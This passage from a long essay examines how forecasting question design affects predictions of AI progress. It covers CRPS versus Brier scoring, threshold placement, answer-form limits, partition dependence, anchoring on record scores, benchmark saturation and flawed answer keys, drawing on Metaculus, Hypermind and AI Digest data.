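When forecasts were scored by CRPS, the more capable models did better at 30 turns ahead (rank correlation between capability and accuracy of +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42). On yes/no questions about the same worlds, they did better at long range too (+0.45). Merrill and colleagues found the same contrast when they calculated Brier scores from the percentile forecasts, so it isn't due to the models treating the two formats differently.

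The cause was at the top of the distribution, where the more capable models recognised exponential growth and raised their 90th percentiles to follow it. Wars or other shocks then ended the growth. A typical yes/no question was whether a treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. A model that allows for twice the present treasury and one that allows for a thousand times as much can give the same answer to that question, so they can't be distinguished with one threshold.

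Merrill and colleagues got similar results with simulated epidemics, but the more capable models did better again when growth was steady and linear. On American measles records from 1928 to 1962, CRPS at long range got worse as capability increased, while the Brier score hardly changed. Apart from the linear series, these are all series in which fast growth can suddenly stop. AI revenue and computing power have also grown quickly, so asking whether they will pass a modest threshold could fail to reveal the same kind of error, though the experiments did not cover them.

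CRPS also has a weakness: when the quantity has no upper limit, a few very large misses can dominate the average. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) compared nine models on matched questions from the same game, such as how many cities a civilisation would have and whether it would have more than 25. GPT-5.1 was best on the yes/no questions and o3 on the numeric ones. To average over different quantities, Lee and colleagues divided each CRPS by a fixed range, using 40 for cities, 60 for technologies and 2,000 for treasuries. The result depends on the ranges chosen.

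### Metaculus's record in 2023

The choice of range matters for one of the best-known records of AI forecasting. In 2023, Metaculus scored its community's forecasts on all the AI questions that had resolved by then, 64 of them yes/no and 88 numeric. It averaged each question's score over the time the question was open.

| | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Numeric questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
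| Metaculus community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline forecast is 50% on every yes/no question and an even spread of probability over the range on every numeric question. The analysis was partly a reply to a claim that Metaculus's yes/no forecasts on AI were close to chance. Metaculus pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 40% forecasts come true 40% of the time, would expect a Brier score worse than 0.207 on any question with a true probability between about 30% and 70%.

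So a question writer who places every threshold at even odds guarantees poor Brier scores, however good the forecasters are. Threshold placement also complicates comparisons between subjects. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy in the same year mentions an earlier finding that Metaculus scored worse on some of its AI questions than on its questions in general. Brier scores alone can't show whether AI is harder to predict than other subjects or whether the AI questions had thresholds closer to even odds.

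Metaculus concluded that its community did considerably better on the numeric questions. It described the Brier score and CRPS as roughly comparable, since CRPS is an average of Brier scores across thresholds. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most thresholds in a wide range are easy to forecast. If nearly everyone expects a value between 50 and 80 and the range runs from 0 to 1,000, over nine-tenths of the thresholds are as easy as whether a benchmark record of 50% will stay above 5%.

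The baselines already reflect part of this difference between numeric and yes/no questions. On a numeric question, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly across the range will score about 0.17 on average if results are equally likely to fall anywhere in it, which is well below the yes/no baseline. Relative to the baseline for each question type, the community's error was 17% lower on yes/no questions and 44% lower on numeric ones.

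But dividing by the baseline doesn't remove the effect of the range. Suppose forecaster A's curve, centred at 55 with a standard deviation of 10, is a forecast of a company's revenue in billions of dollars, and the revenue turns out to be $70 billion. A's CRPS is 19% better than the baseline if the question's range is $0 to $100 billion, and 96% better if the range is $0 to $1,000 billion. The community's advantage on numeric questions could therefore come from skill, wide ranges or both.

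The 88 numeric results are still good evidence that the community knew something. When Metaculus resampled its questions to test how much luck could change the score, the chance of doing as badly as the baseline was below 0.1%. But the record covers only questions that resolved before mid-2023, when most of the models people ask about today did not exist.

A statistical remedy for easy thresholds comes from weather forecasting. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) describes forecasts of radar signals in which differences between dry readings, all far below the level that indicates rain, dominate the CRPS. Its solution is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which treats any forecast or result below a chosen level as if it were exactly at that level. Differences below that level then don't affect the score, and forecasters still get their best expected score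 by reporting what they believe.

Someone who cares only about whether AI systems pass 80% on a benchmark, and by how much, could score forecasts in the same way. Whoever chooses the level still has to decide which scores matter, as the writer of a yes/no question does, but can do so after collecting the full forecast distributions.

### What the answer form lets people say

Numeric questions also have a kind of threshold at each end of their range. Older numeric questions on Metaculus had "closed" limits, so forecasters could not place any probability outside the range. Newer ones can have open limits, where forecasters give a single probability that the result will fall above the top or below the bottom. Closed limits cause no problem for a test scored from 0 to 100%. For revenue or a date, an open limit can show that a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a result beyond the range, but not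 whether they mean slightly beyond it or ten times as far.

Other forms restrict the shape of the forecast, as in a contest that became a standard example of people underestimating AI. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine learning research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts on the prize-contest site Hypermind. People predicted the record score on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark.

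Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level. On MATH, the record at the time was 6.9%, the crowd's central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. The corresponding figures for MMLU were 49.8%, 57.1% and about 68%. Both results were far out in the upper tails of the crowd's distributions. The crowd had not expected the MATH record to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that it expected so much progress.

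Results on the other two benchmarks fell within the range the crowd had considered plausible. Progress was somewhat faster than the crowd expected on one that tests video recognition, and somewhat slower on one that tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

If the questions had been yes/no, with thresholds at the crowd's medians, MATH and MMLU would both have resolved Yes, and the two errors would have looked similar. The numeric questions showed that the crowd's median was about 11 points too low on MMLU and nearly 38 points too low on MATH. The MATH result also shows how much can depend on a deadline, because Google published it on 30 June, the last day that counted.

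Hypermind's form limited the standard deviation forecasters could enter on some questions, which may explain part of the surprise. Eli Lifland, who took part, complained that the limits seemed arbitrary, varied between questions and made both his forecasts and the crowd's too narrow. In his notes on MMLU, he wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result without the limit.

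He did not think the limit explained his underestimate on MATH, because his forecast there was narrower than the maximum the form allowed. He would probably have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus permits, but he was 90% sure the actual score would still have been above his 95th percentile.

A bell curve centred on the crowd's forecast would need a standard deviation of about 7 points to put the MMLU result at its 95th percentile, and about 23 points to do the same for MATH. The MATH curve, centred on 12.7%, would then put over a quarter of its probability on scores below zero. To allow properly for a result like 50%, forecasters needed a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, which a higher limit on the standard deviation alone would not have given them.

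A forecast made without Hypermind's form was also too low. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software that accepts a curve of any shape. The actual score in 2022, 50.3%, was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. So the form's limit may account for some of the error on MMLU, but most of the error on MATH came from the forecasters' beliefs.

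The next round, for June 2023, supports the same conclusion. The MATH record rose to 69.6%. Steinhardt had published his own distributions in July 2022, and the results were at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's crowd had an extra month of information and forecast MATH well, but the MMLU result was again far outside its distribution.

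A limit on spread can't explain all of that miss, because people could still move the centre of their forecast. In July 2022 the Hypermind median for MMLU was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had argued would come from combining two existing methods. These comparisons can't show exactly how much harm the form did, because they cover only two benchmarks and the groups of forecasters overlap.

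### How the categories on offer change the answer

The forms discussed so far prevent people from expressing what they believe. A form can also influence the belief they report. The probability people give to an event depends on how the possibilities are divided up, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that people assigning probabilities to a set of categories lean towards giving each an equal share. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. The effect appeared for continuous quantities as well as for separate events. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible.

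A simple model, similar to the one in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treats the stated probability as a weighted average of the person's underlying belief and an equal share:

stated probability = (1 − *λ*) × belief + *λ* × 1/*N*

*N* is the number of categories and *λ* is the strength of the effect. Suppose someone believes a benchmark record has a 10% chance of reaching 75%, and *λ* is 0.2. If the question is yes/no, *N* is 2 and the person will say 18%. If "75% or more" is one of seven bands, they will say 11%. If the question's author then splits that band in two, the person's probabilities for the two parts will add up to 13%.

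By this reasoning, yes/no questions inflate the chances of unlikely results, most of all at the extreme thresholds at the end of a ladder. With bands, the probability that equal shares give to a range of scores depends on where the question writer draws the lines. The Good Judgment Open question about Humanity's Last Exam has one band for everything below 40% and six above. Equal shares across the seven bands would put 86% of the probability on scores of 40% or more, before a forecaster has considered any evidence about AI.

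Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. People who consider whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week tend to think of two possibilities, while people who consider which day will be hottest tend to think of seven. In a 2003 experiment by the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, people gave a job candidate a median 40% chance of success with the first kind of wording and 23% with the second.

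Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most scenarios where people estimated probabilities, including the one about the job candidate, but it was weaker than in the original. They found no consistent support for it in an experiment where people chose between bets. The effect seems real but less dependable than the early studies suggested.

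Partition dependence persists when people bet money. Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and colleagues (2013) looked for it in prediction markets in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, one group of traders bet on whether the Miami Heat would win 4 to 7 playoff games or 8 to 11, while another group had a single range of 4 to 11. The two narrower ranges together got a higher probability than the single range, although they cover the same results.

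The researchers found similar patterns in 153 markets that Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran on economic statistics, and in betting on horse races. Neither set of data came from an experiment, so each result could have other explanations, but the researchers argue that no other single theory fits all four of their studies.

None of this research used forecasts of AI benchmarks. The effect shrinks with knowledge, so specialists who follow a benchmark closely should be less affected. It could be stronger on questions about new benchmarks or unfamiliar abilities, where even specialists know little.

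Question writers can reduce the influence of bands by asking for percentiles instead, such as the score that the record has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Lee and colleagues did this with language models, but used bands in a small pilot with ten people. The group's average forecast scored about the same as a forecast that gave every band an equal probability. The participants may have found the game hard to predict, or the bands may have led them to spread their probabilities more evenly. Testing a second group with different bands would help to separate the two explanations, and people who write AI questions could run the same check by giving half of their forecasters a different set.

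## Thresholds set from the latest score

The easiest way to choose a threshold is to set it a little above the current record. If the best score on a benchmark is 50%, the question might be whether any system will exceed 55% by December. Numeric questions have no threshold, but their writers often show forecasters the record beside the question.

When a threshold is set just above the record, forecasters are mostly predicting whether there will be any improvement soon. If the question states the record, they may also start from that number and move too little away from it.

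### Will there be any improvement soon?

How much we learn from a threshold just above the record depends on the deadline. Suppose new records arrive at random, either about once a month or about once every three months, and an observer considers the two rates equally likely. With a two-month deadline, the chance of at least one new record is 86% at the faster rate and 49% at the slower one, so the observer gains an average of 0.12 bits of information about which rate is right by learning whether a record was set. With a one-year deadline, the chance is at least 98% at either rate, and the observer gains only 0.01 bits.

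Some records stand for a long time. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, stayed at 90.94% from June 2021 to February 2023. A question about whether the best score would pass 91% would have resolved No with any deadline in that period.

A record score can't fall, except through corrections like the small one Anthropic made to its score on Humanity's Last Exam. A forecast of no change can therefore only be too low, but it can be too low by a lot. For example, when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the FrontierMath record rose from 2% to 24%.

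### Starting from a number and adjusting too little

Psychologists call this effect on forecasters anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

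A common measure of the effect is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median answer after high number − median answer after low number) / (high number − low number)

An index of 0 means the numbers did not affect the answers, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the numbers. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

Unlike a random number, the latest benchmark record is relevant to a forecast, so a forecaster should start from it. Anchoring means giving that number more influence than it deserves. Someone who predicts 60% when the record is 50% hasn't necessarily anchored, even if the result is 80%. To detect anchoring, researchers can show different people different numbers, or check whether forecasts in a large set tend to err toward the starting value.

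Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, used the first method with true and relevant numbers. They added 62 questions to a mobile game in which people predict events such as stock prices and flight times. Every player saw one hint and could unlock a second, which gave a randomly assigned high or low past value. For a flight from Toronto to Paris, one group learned that the longest recent flight had taken 6 hours 51 minutes, and the other that the shortest had taken 6 hours 23 minutes.

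The average anchoring index was 0.61. Players who had been accurate before the experiment were about as susceptible to anchoring as the others. A hint close to what people already expected also made their answers more alike, so a plausible printed number could make forecasters look more certain as a group. The effect was larger when the second hint was an invented forecast from a member of the game's staff.

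The index overstates the bias, because it is reasonable to respond somewhat to a true fact about past flights. But professionals also seem to rely too much on recent values. *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices* (Campbell and Sharpe, 2007) found that experts' forecasts of monthly US economic statistics from 1990 to 2006 were systematically too close to the previous months' figures.

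An experiment in a prediction market, however, found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw the current price from the start and people who first made their own estimates. In *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring*, Olson, Twardy and colleagues (2014) randomly required half of the people who registered for a market on world events to give their lowest, highest and best estimates before seeing the price. When these people later traded, they moved towards the price, and their trades resembled those of the other group. Olson and colleagues concluded that the price's influence was not a harmful bias, but only 225 people traded on the questions that resolved, so the experiment could have missed a modest one.

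Forecasters are often right to move towards a market price because it already combines many people's views of the future, whereas a benchmark record describes only the present. The economic statistics are more similar to a benchmark record, but unlike a record, they can fall. No experiment discussed here randomly varied the record that AI forecasters saw.

### The AI Digest survey

The largest set of AI forecasts made with the record score in view comes from a survey by the website AI Digest and researchers at the AI Futures Project. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Respondents forecast scores on five benchmarks, four of OpenAI's risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. Each benchmark question listed the best AI scores at the time, and human scores where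 they existed.

The table shows the benchmark results, using figures from Epoch AI. On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. The last column is the median respondent's expected gain divided by the actual gain, both measured from the record in the second column.

| Benchmark | Record before o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
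|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

If respondents had stayed too close to the printed records, the shares in the last column would tend to be below 100%. Two are well below, two are close and one is well above. The median respondent expected large gains on every benchmark, so any anchoring was too weak to make people predict little change. On public concern, respondents moved much too far from the starting value. They expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem to rise from under 0.5% to 2%, but it reached about 0.6%.

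The survey can't isolate the effect of the printed record, because every respondent saw one. The human scores may also have influenced their forecasts. On OSWorld, computer science students had completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the median forecast of 60% falls between that figure and the AI record.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would include the result. If the printed records had made people overconfident, the result would have fallen outside these ranges too often. The ranges included the result 86% to 87% of the time on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. These rates are close to the expected 80%, although only about 130 to 150 people gave valid ranges for each benchmark, and they may have been unusually careful.

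The forecast for Cybench had the largest error, and the record score listed for it was wrong. The organisers listed 35% because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and reported 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have put their median at 72% and halved the error. But respondents might have expected a smaller or larger gain if they had known about the 45% score.

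Respondents' explanations suggest other causes too. According to Epoch AI, some called the benchmark hard without considering how fast scores had been rising. Many also thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability, for fear of scrutiny.

### What changed when o3 appeared

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. Of the 413 people whose forecasts the organisers scored, AI Futures Project counts 138 who predicted before the announcement and 275 after it. This made the survey a natural experiment, because the two groups answered the same questions with different information.

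The effect was greatest on FrontierMath, a benchmark less than two months old. At the end of 2024, o3's score was already higher than the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. That forecast turned out to be about 30 percentage points too low, while the median forecast made after the announcement was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but mainly because the two groups' errors offset each other.

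Those errors imply an earlier median of roughly 10% and a later one of roughly 50%, so forecasts rose by about 40 points when the record rose by 22. If forecasters had added the same expected gain to the new record, their forecasts would have risen by only 22 points. They seem to have treated o3 as evidence that progress would be faster from then on. Epoch AI's reviewer, who wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, admits to making the same mistake.

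People chose when to take the survey, so those who answered in January may have differed from those who answered in early December in ways unrelated to o3. But such differences probably explain at most a small part of the 40-point gap.

Some of the later group's error may come from how the starting score was measured. The organisers arrived at 24% by taking the score of about 25% that OpenAI had reported from its own tests and adjusting it for uncertainty about o3's cost. The survey's final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores. The highest score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was about 18.7%.

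| | Starting score | Final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in the survey | 24% | 40.7% | 16.7 points |
| Measured by Epoch AI throughout | 18.7% | 40.7% | 22.0 points |

Someone who correctly predicted a gain of 22 points on Epoch AI's tests, but added it to the printed 24%, would have forecast 46%, which is about five points too high. That is around half of the later group's error. The mismatch would be more serious in a yes/no question. If an author set a threshold of 25% because a company had reported 24%, an independent tester might find the best system still more than six points short.

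On SWE-bench Verified, the organisers and the later analysis used different records. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, and Epoch AI lists that score as the record after the announcement. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts and their rules allowed only one. By their rules, the record rose from 55% to 62% in December and reached 70% by May. Some respondents reasoned from 55% and others from about 72%, because the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after it opened.

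The median forecast of SWE-bench scores was seven points too high, even though a low starting figure should have made forecasts too low. Many respondents expected AI companies to keep optimising for this popular benchmark and scores to climb quickly to around 90%. Their beliefs about the trend evidently affected their forecasts more than the starting figure did.

For two other questions, the starting score and the result also came from different sets of tasks. The RE-Bench result covers five of the original seven tasks, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The difference between the starting score and the result therefore reflects both progress in AI and changes in the test.

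### An outdated revenue figure

The survey's clearest problem with a starting value was on the revenue question, which asked for the combined annualised revenue (latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The starting figures printed in the survey added up to $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Relative to the result, this was the largest error on any of the survey's questions about AI's progress. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% ranges included the result.

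Most of the $4.7 billion was OpenAI's revenue, and that figure dated from August 2024. End-of-year figures would have put the total at about $6.4 billion. A forecaster who applied the right growth multiple to the $4.7 billion would therefore have got too low an answer.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence and came third in the survey, thinks this is what happened to her own forecast of about $17 billion. She had taken the question to mean total revenue during 2025, and at first blamed that misreading. She then realised she must have multiplied the printed figure by her expected growth, which would give the same answer under either reading.

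Multiplying the latest figure by a growth rate is a sensible method, and it fails here because the figure was old, so the error may not be anchoring. The distinction matters to question writers because a newer number would have helped Cotra and a warning about psychological bias would not.

The old figure accounts for less than half of the error. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times from the printed baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, still more than $8 billion too low. Actual growth was about 4.8 times. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion from the respondents who explained their reasoning. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

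### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

An older contest provides more questions about records. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned it in 2019, and it began in December 2020 with a prize pool of $50,000 (Metaculus, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the results for Open Philanthropy. The contest's 111 questions had deadlines from six months to over six years away, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

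Of those 69 questions, 26 were about the record on a single benchmark, six were about indexes of benchmark performance, and the other 37 were about computing power, the economy, and numbers of research papers. The questions show how people forecast records, but because all 69 were numeric, they can't show what happens when an author sets a yes/no threshold from the record.

Prieto tested for bias by finding the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which each result fell. If forecasts are unbiased, about as many results should fall in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter. Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. It also slightly overestimated the economic measures, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

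On the 26 questions about a single record, 14 results were better than the crowd's 75th percentile, about twice as many as one would expect. The pattern was strongest on the shortest questions, the nine with a deadline in June 2021. Six of those results were better than the 75th percentile, and the other three were within 0.03 of the crowd's median. One would expect this if people mostly predict that a record will stand, since they would be almost exactly right when it does and underestimate progress when it doesn't.

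COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in pictures, is a typical example. When forecasting closed in February 2021 on Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2020), the crowd gave half of its probability to scores between about 57.4 and 57.9, which would have been almost no change. A paper beat the record about a month later, and the question resolved at 58.7.

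The misses were often tiny in absolute terms. On Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020), the crowd predicted 86.6% and the result was 86.78%. The result still fell in the upper part of the crowd's distribution, because the crowd had put most of its probability within a few tenths of a point. This is a good forecast for someone who wants to know whether AI is getting much better at recognising images, although it would score badly against a forecast that allowed for a new record.

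Anchoring is one explanation for these short-term misses. As weeks passed without a new result, forecasters may have moved their forecasts towards the current record and forgotten how often such records are broken. On one index of image classification, the crowd's early forecasts were close to the eventual result and then declined. Research conferences also make progress uneven, since many papers appear at once after a quiet period.

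But forecasts did not stay near the record when the deadline was further away. Nine of the 26 questions had a deadline in February 2023. Three of those results were above the crowd's 75th percentile and four were below its 25th. On some benchmarks, forecasters with two years to go expected improvement that never came. For example, on WikiSQL, which tests whether a system can turn ordinary questions into database queries, the crowd expected 91.6%, but the record was still 87.8%, the same as in June 2021.

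The 26 results also provide less evidence than 26 independent results would, because several benchmarks appear two or three times with different deadlines. One paper could make the crowd look too cautious on more than one question. On Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, the crowd's forecast was below the record on a public leaderboard throughout the time the question was open. The question's description implied a different record, so people may have been predicting from the wrong number.

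The tournament's accuracy was poor by Metaculus's standards. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on the site. Spreading probability evenly across the range scores zero, and about 70% of the forecasts did better than that. Accuracy was no worse on questions that resolved longer after closing.

In a comment on a forum copy of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), a Metaculus employee objected that 70% is not as bad as it sounds. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will outscore a forecast that gives every total the same probability only two times in three, because the less likely totals sometimes come up. The employee also thought comparing scores at closing time was unfair, since many of these questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus.

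The employee also asked how likely the bias on benchmarks was to recur in new questions. The AI Digest survey is a partial answer, although it had different forecasters and its questions looked much further ahead than those in the tournament's first round. Its respondents underestimated two benchmarks by a wide margin, overestimated one and were nearly right on the other two. These results weakly support a lasting tendency to underestimate scores, but they don't show that forecasts made with the current record in view will always be too low.

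### When a record is a useful starting point

A threshold near the record is reasonable for a question with a short deadline. It is often uncertain whether anyone will beat a record in the next two months, and forecasters get the answer soon enough to learn from it. Asking many such questions also makes it possible to find out fairly quickly whose probabilities are too high or too low.

Printing the record also lets people who disagree start from the same facts. Without it, one forecaster may predict 60% because they expect slow progress, while another may predict 60% because they don't know that the best system has already reached 50%. The risk, as the revenue question shows, is that if everyone uses the same wrong number, their forecasts will be off in the same direction, and averaging more of them won't remove the error.

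Records have also become outdated quickly. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

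On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount the median expert expected by the end of December, and had passed the public's median forecast. A yes/no question with a two-hour threshold would have been settled before the last panellists answered.

Setting the threshold far above the latest score doesn't always help. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, about five times the record of 4 hours 49 minutes. By early March, this prediction already looked clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

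Thresholds that follow the record are also hard to compare across years. Suppose an author asks every January whether the record on a benchmark will rise by more than ten points, and the answer is Yes three times in a row. The gains could have been 11 points each year, or they could have grown from 11 to 20 to 35, and the answers would be the same. The crowd's probabilities wouldn't show whether progress sped up either, since 70% in one year and 70% in the next would refer to different scores.

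A fixed threshold avoids this problem. The AI Digest survey could have asked each year for several years when AI would match the students' 72.4% on a frozen set of OSWorld tasks, and any change in the forecasts would have shown a change in expectations. The current record would still be useful background, especially with its date, the tester's name and a few earlier scores. Seeing that a record rose from 12% to 24.5% in half a year gives a forecaster some idea of the trend, which the latest score alone can't provide.

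## Benchmarks near their maximum score

Asking forecasters about the same fixed tasks every year is useful only while the best systems score well below the maximum. Near the maximum, a benchmark is saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best systems from one another. People can then forecast the record score almost perfectly without revealing much about how capable they expect AI to be.

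### Why scores bunch together at the top

No system can get more than 100% of the tasks right, so gains have to shrink as the top score approaches that limit. Scores often follow an S-curve, rising slowly while nearly every task is too hard, quickly once many tasks become solvable, and slowly again when only the hardest remain.

One way to correct for the flattening is to convert scores into odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. For a score *p*, the logarithm of the odds is

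log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On a logistic curve, the most common form of S-curve, the log-odds rise at a constant rate. Suppose one forecaster expects the best system's odds to triple in a year (a gain of 1.1 in log-odds) and another expects them to rise ninefold (a gain of 2.2).

| Record now | Score if the odds triple | Score if the odds rise ninefold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66.7% | 85.7% | 19.0 points |
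| 94% | 97.9% | 99.3% | 1.4 points |

Although the two people disagree equally about the pace of progress in both rows, their forecasts clearly differ when the record is 40% but seem to agree when it is 94%.

The result may also fail to show who was right. A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and another set of similar tasks would give a slightly different score. With *n* tasks, the standard error of a score is

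SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. Two systems near 80% must be about five points apart before the gap is clearly more than luck, although comparing their answers task by task can reveal smaller differences. At 94%, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, but the gaps between systems shrink faster. With 500 tasks, the 19-point difference in the table is over seven times its standard error, while the 1.4-point difference is less than twice its standard error.

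Log-odds are also an imperfect scale of ability, because using them this way assumes that the last few tasks are harder versions of the rest. Some of those tasks may test something else or be impossible.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how closely the top scores bunch together on 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio *R*. Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), is close to 1 when the scores are too close to tell the top systems apart. It was at least 0.7, which they class as high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Benchmarks with more tasks tended to be less saturated. Saturation did not clearly differ between benchmarks with public and private test questions, but only four had private ones.

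The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. They replaced the number of tasks with its square root to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, so a benchmark with 500 tasks counts as having about 22. If the best and fifth-best scores on a 500-task benchmark are 81% and 77%, the index is 0.90 with this adjustment and 0.09 without it. Using the full number of tasks barely changed the ranking of the 60 benchmarks, but it moved about four-fifths of them into a different category.

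The index can also be high when the top scores are all low. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it may end when a new kind of model solves tasks that all the others failed.

### Mistakes in the answer key

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%, because errors in the answer key can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which uses hidden tests to check AI systems' software repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

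OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so if no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a lower error rate of 5% to 10%, which would put the maximum between 90% and 95%. Epoch AI also found that 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model at some point. For these reasons it doubted that flawed tasks explained why the record score was near 80% at the end of 2025.

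Systems can pass even a flawed task if they saw the solution in training. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them.

This makes forecasts near the maximum score hard to interpret. For example, *AI and Its Consequences* gives an 85% chance that a leading system will score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. That requires passing at least 451 tasks, and only about 418 are outside the flawed group. If OpenAI's audit is right, a system would have to pass at least 33 flawed tasks, so the forecast partly depends on how well AI can guess or remember what the hidden tests require.

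Humanity's Last Exam may have a similar problem. When *Humanity's Last Exam* introduced the benchmark in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible.

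If the whole exam had the same error rate, the ceiling would be about 84%, and a system at 74.2% would already have 88% of the points available for correct answers. But the 99 questions all needed several steps of physical reasoning, so they are not a random sample, and other subjects may have better answer keys. Even for physics questions of this kind, the sample is so small that the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%. Someone who writes a question with a threshold of 85% would need to know the rate much more precisely.

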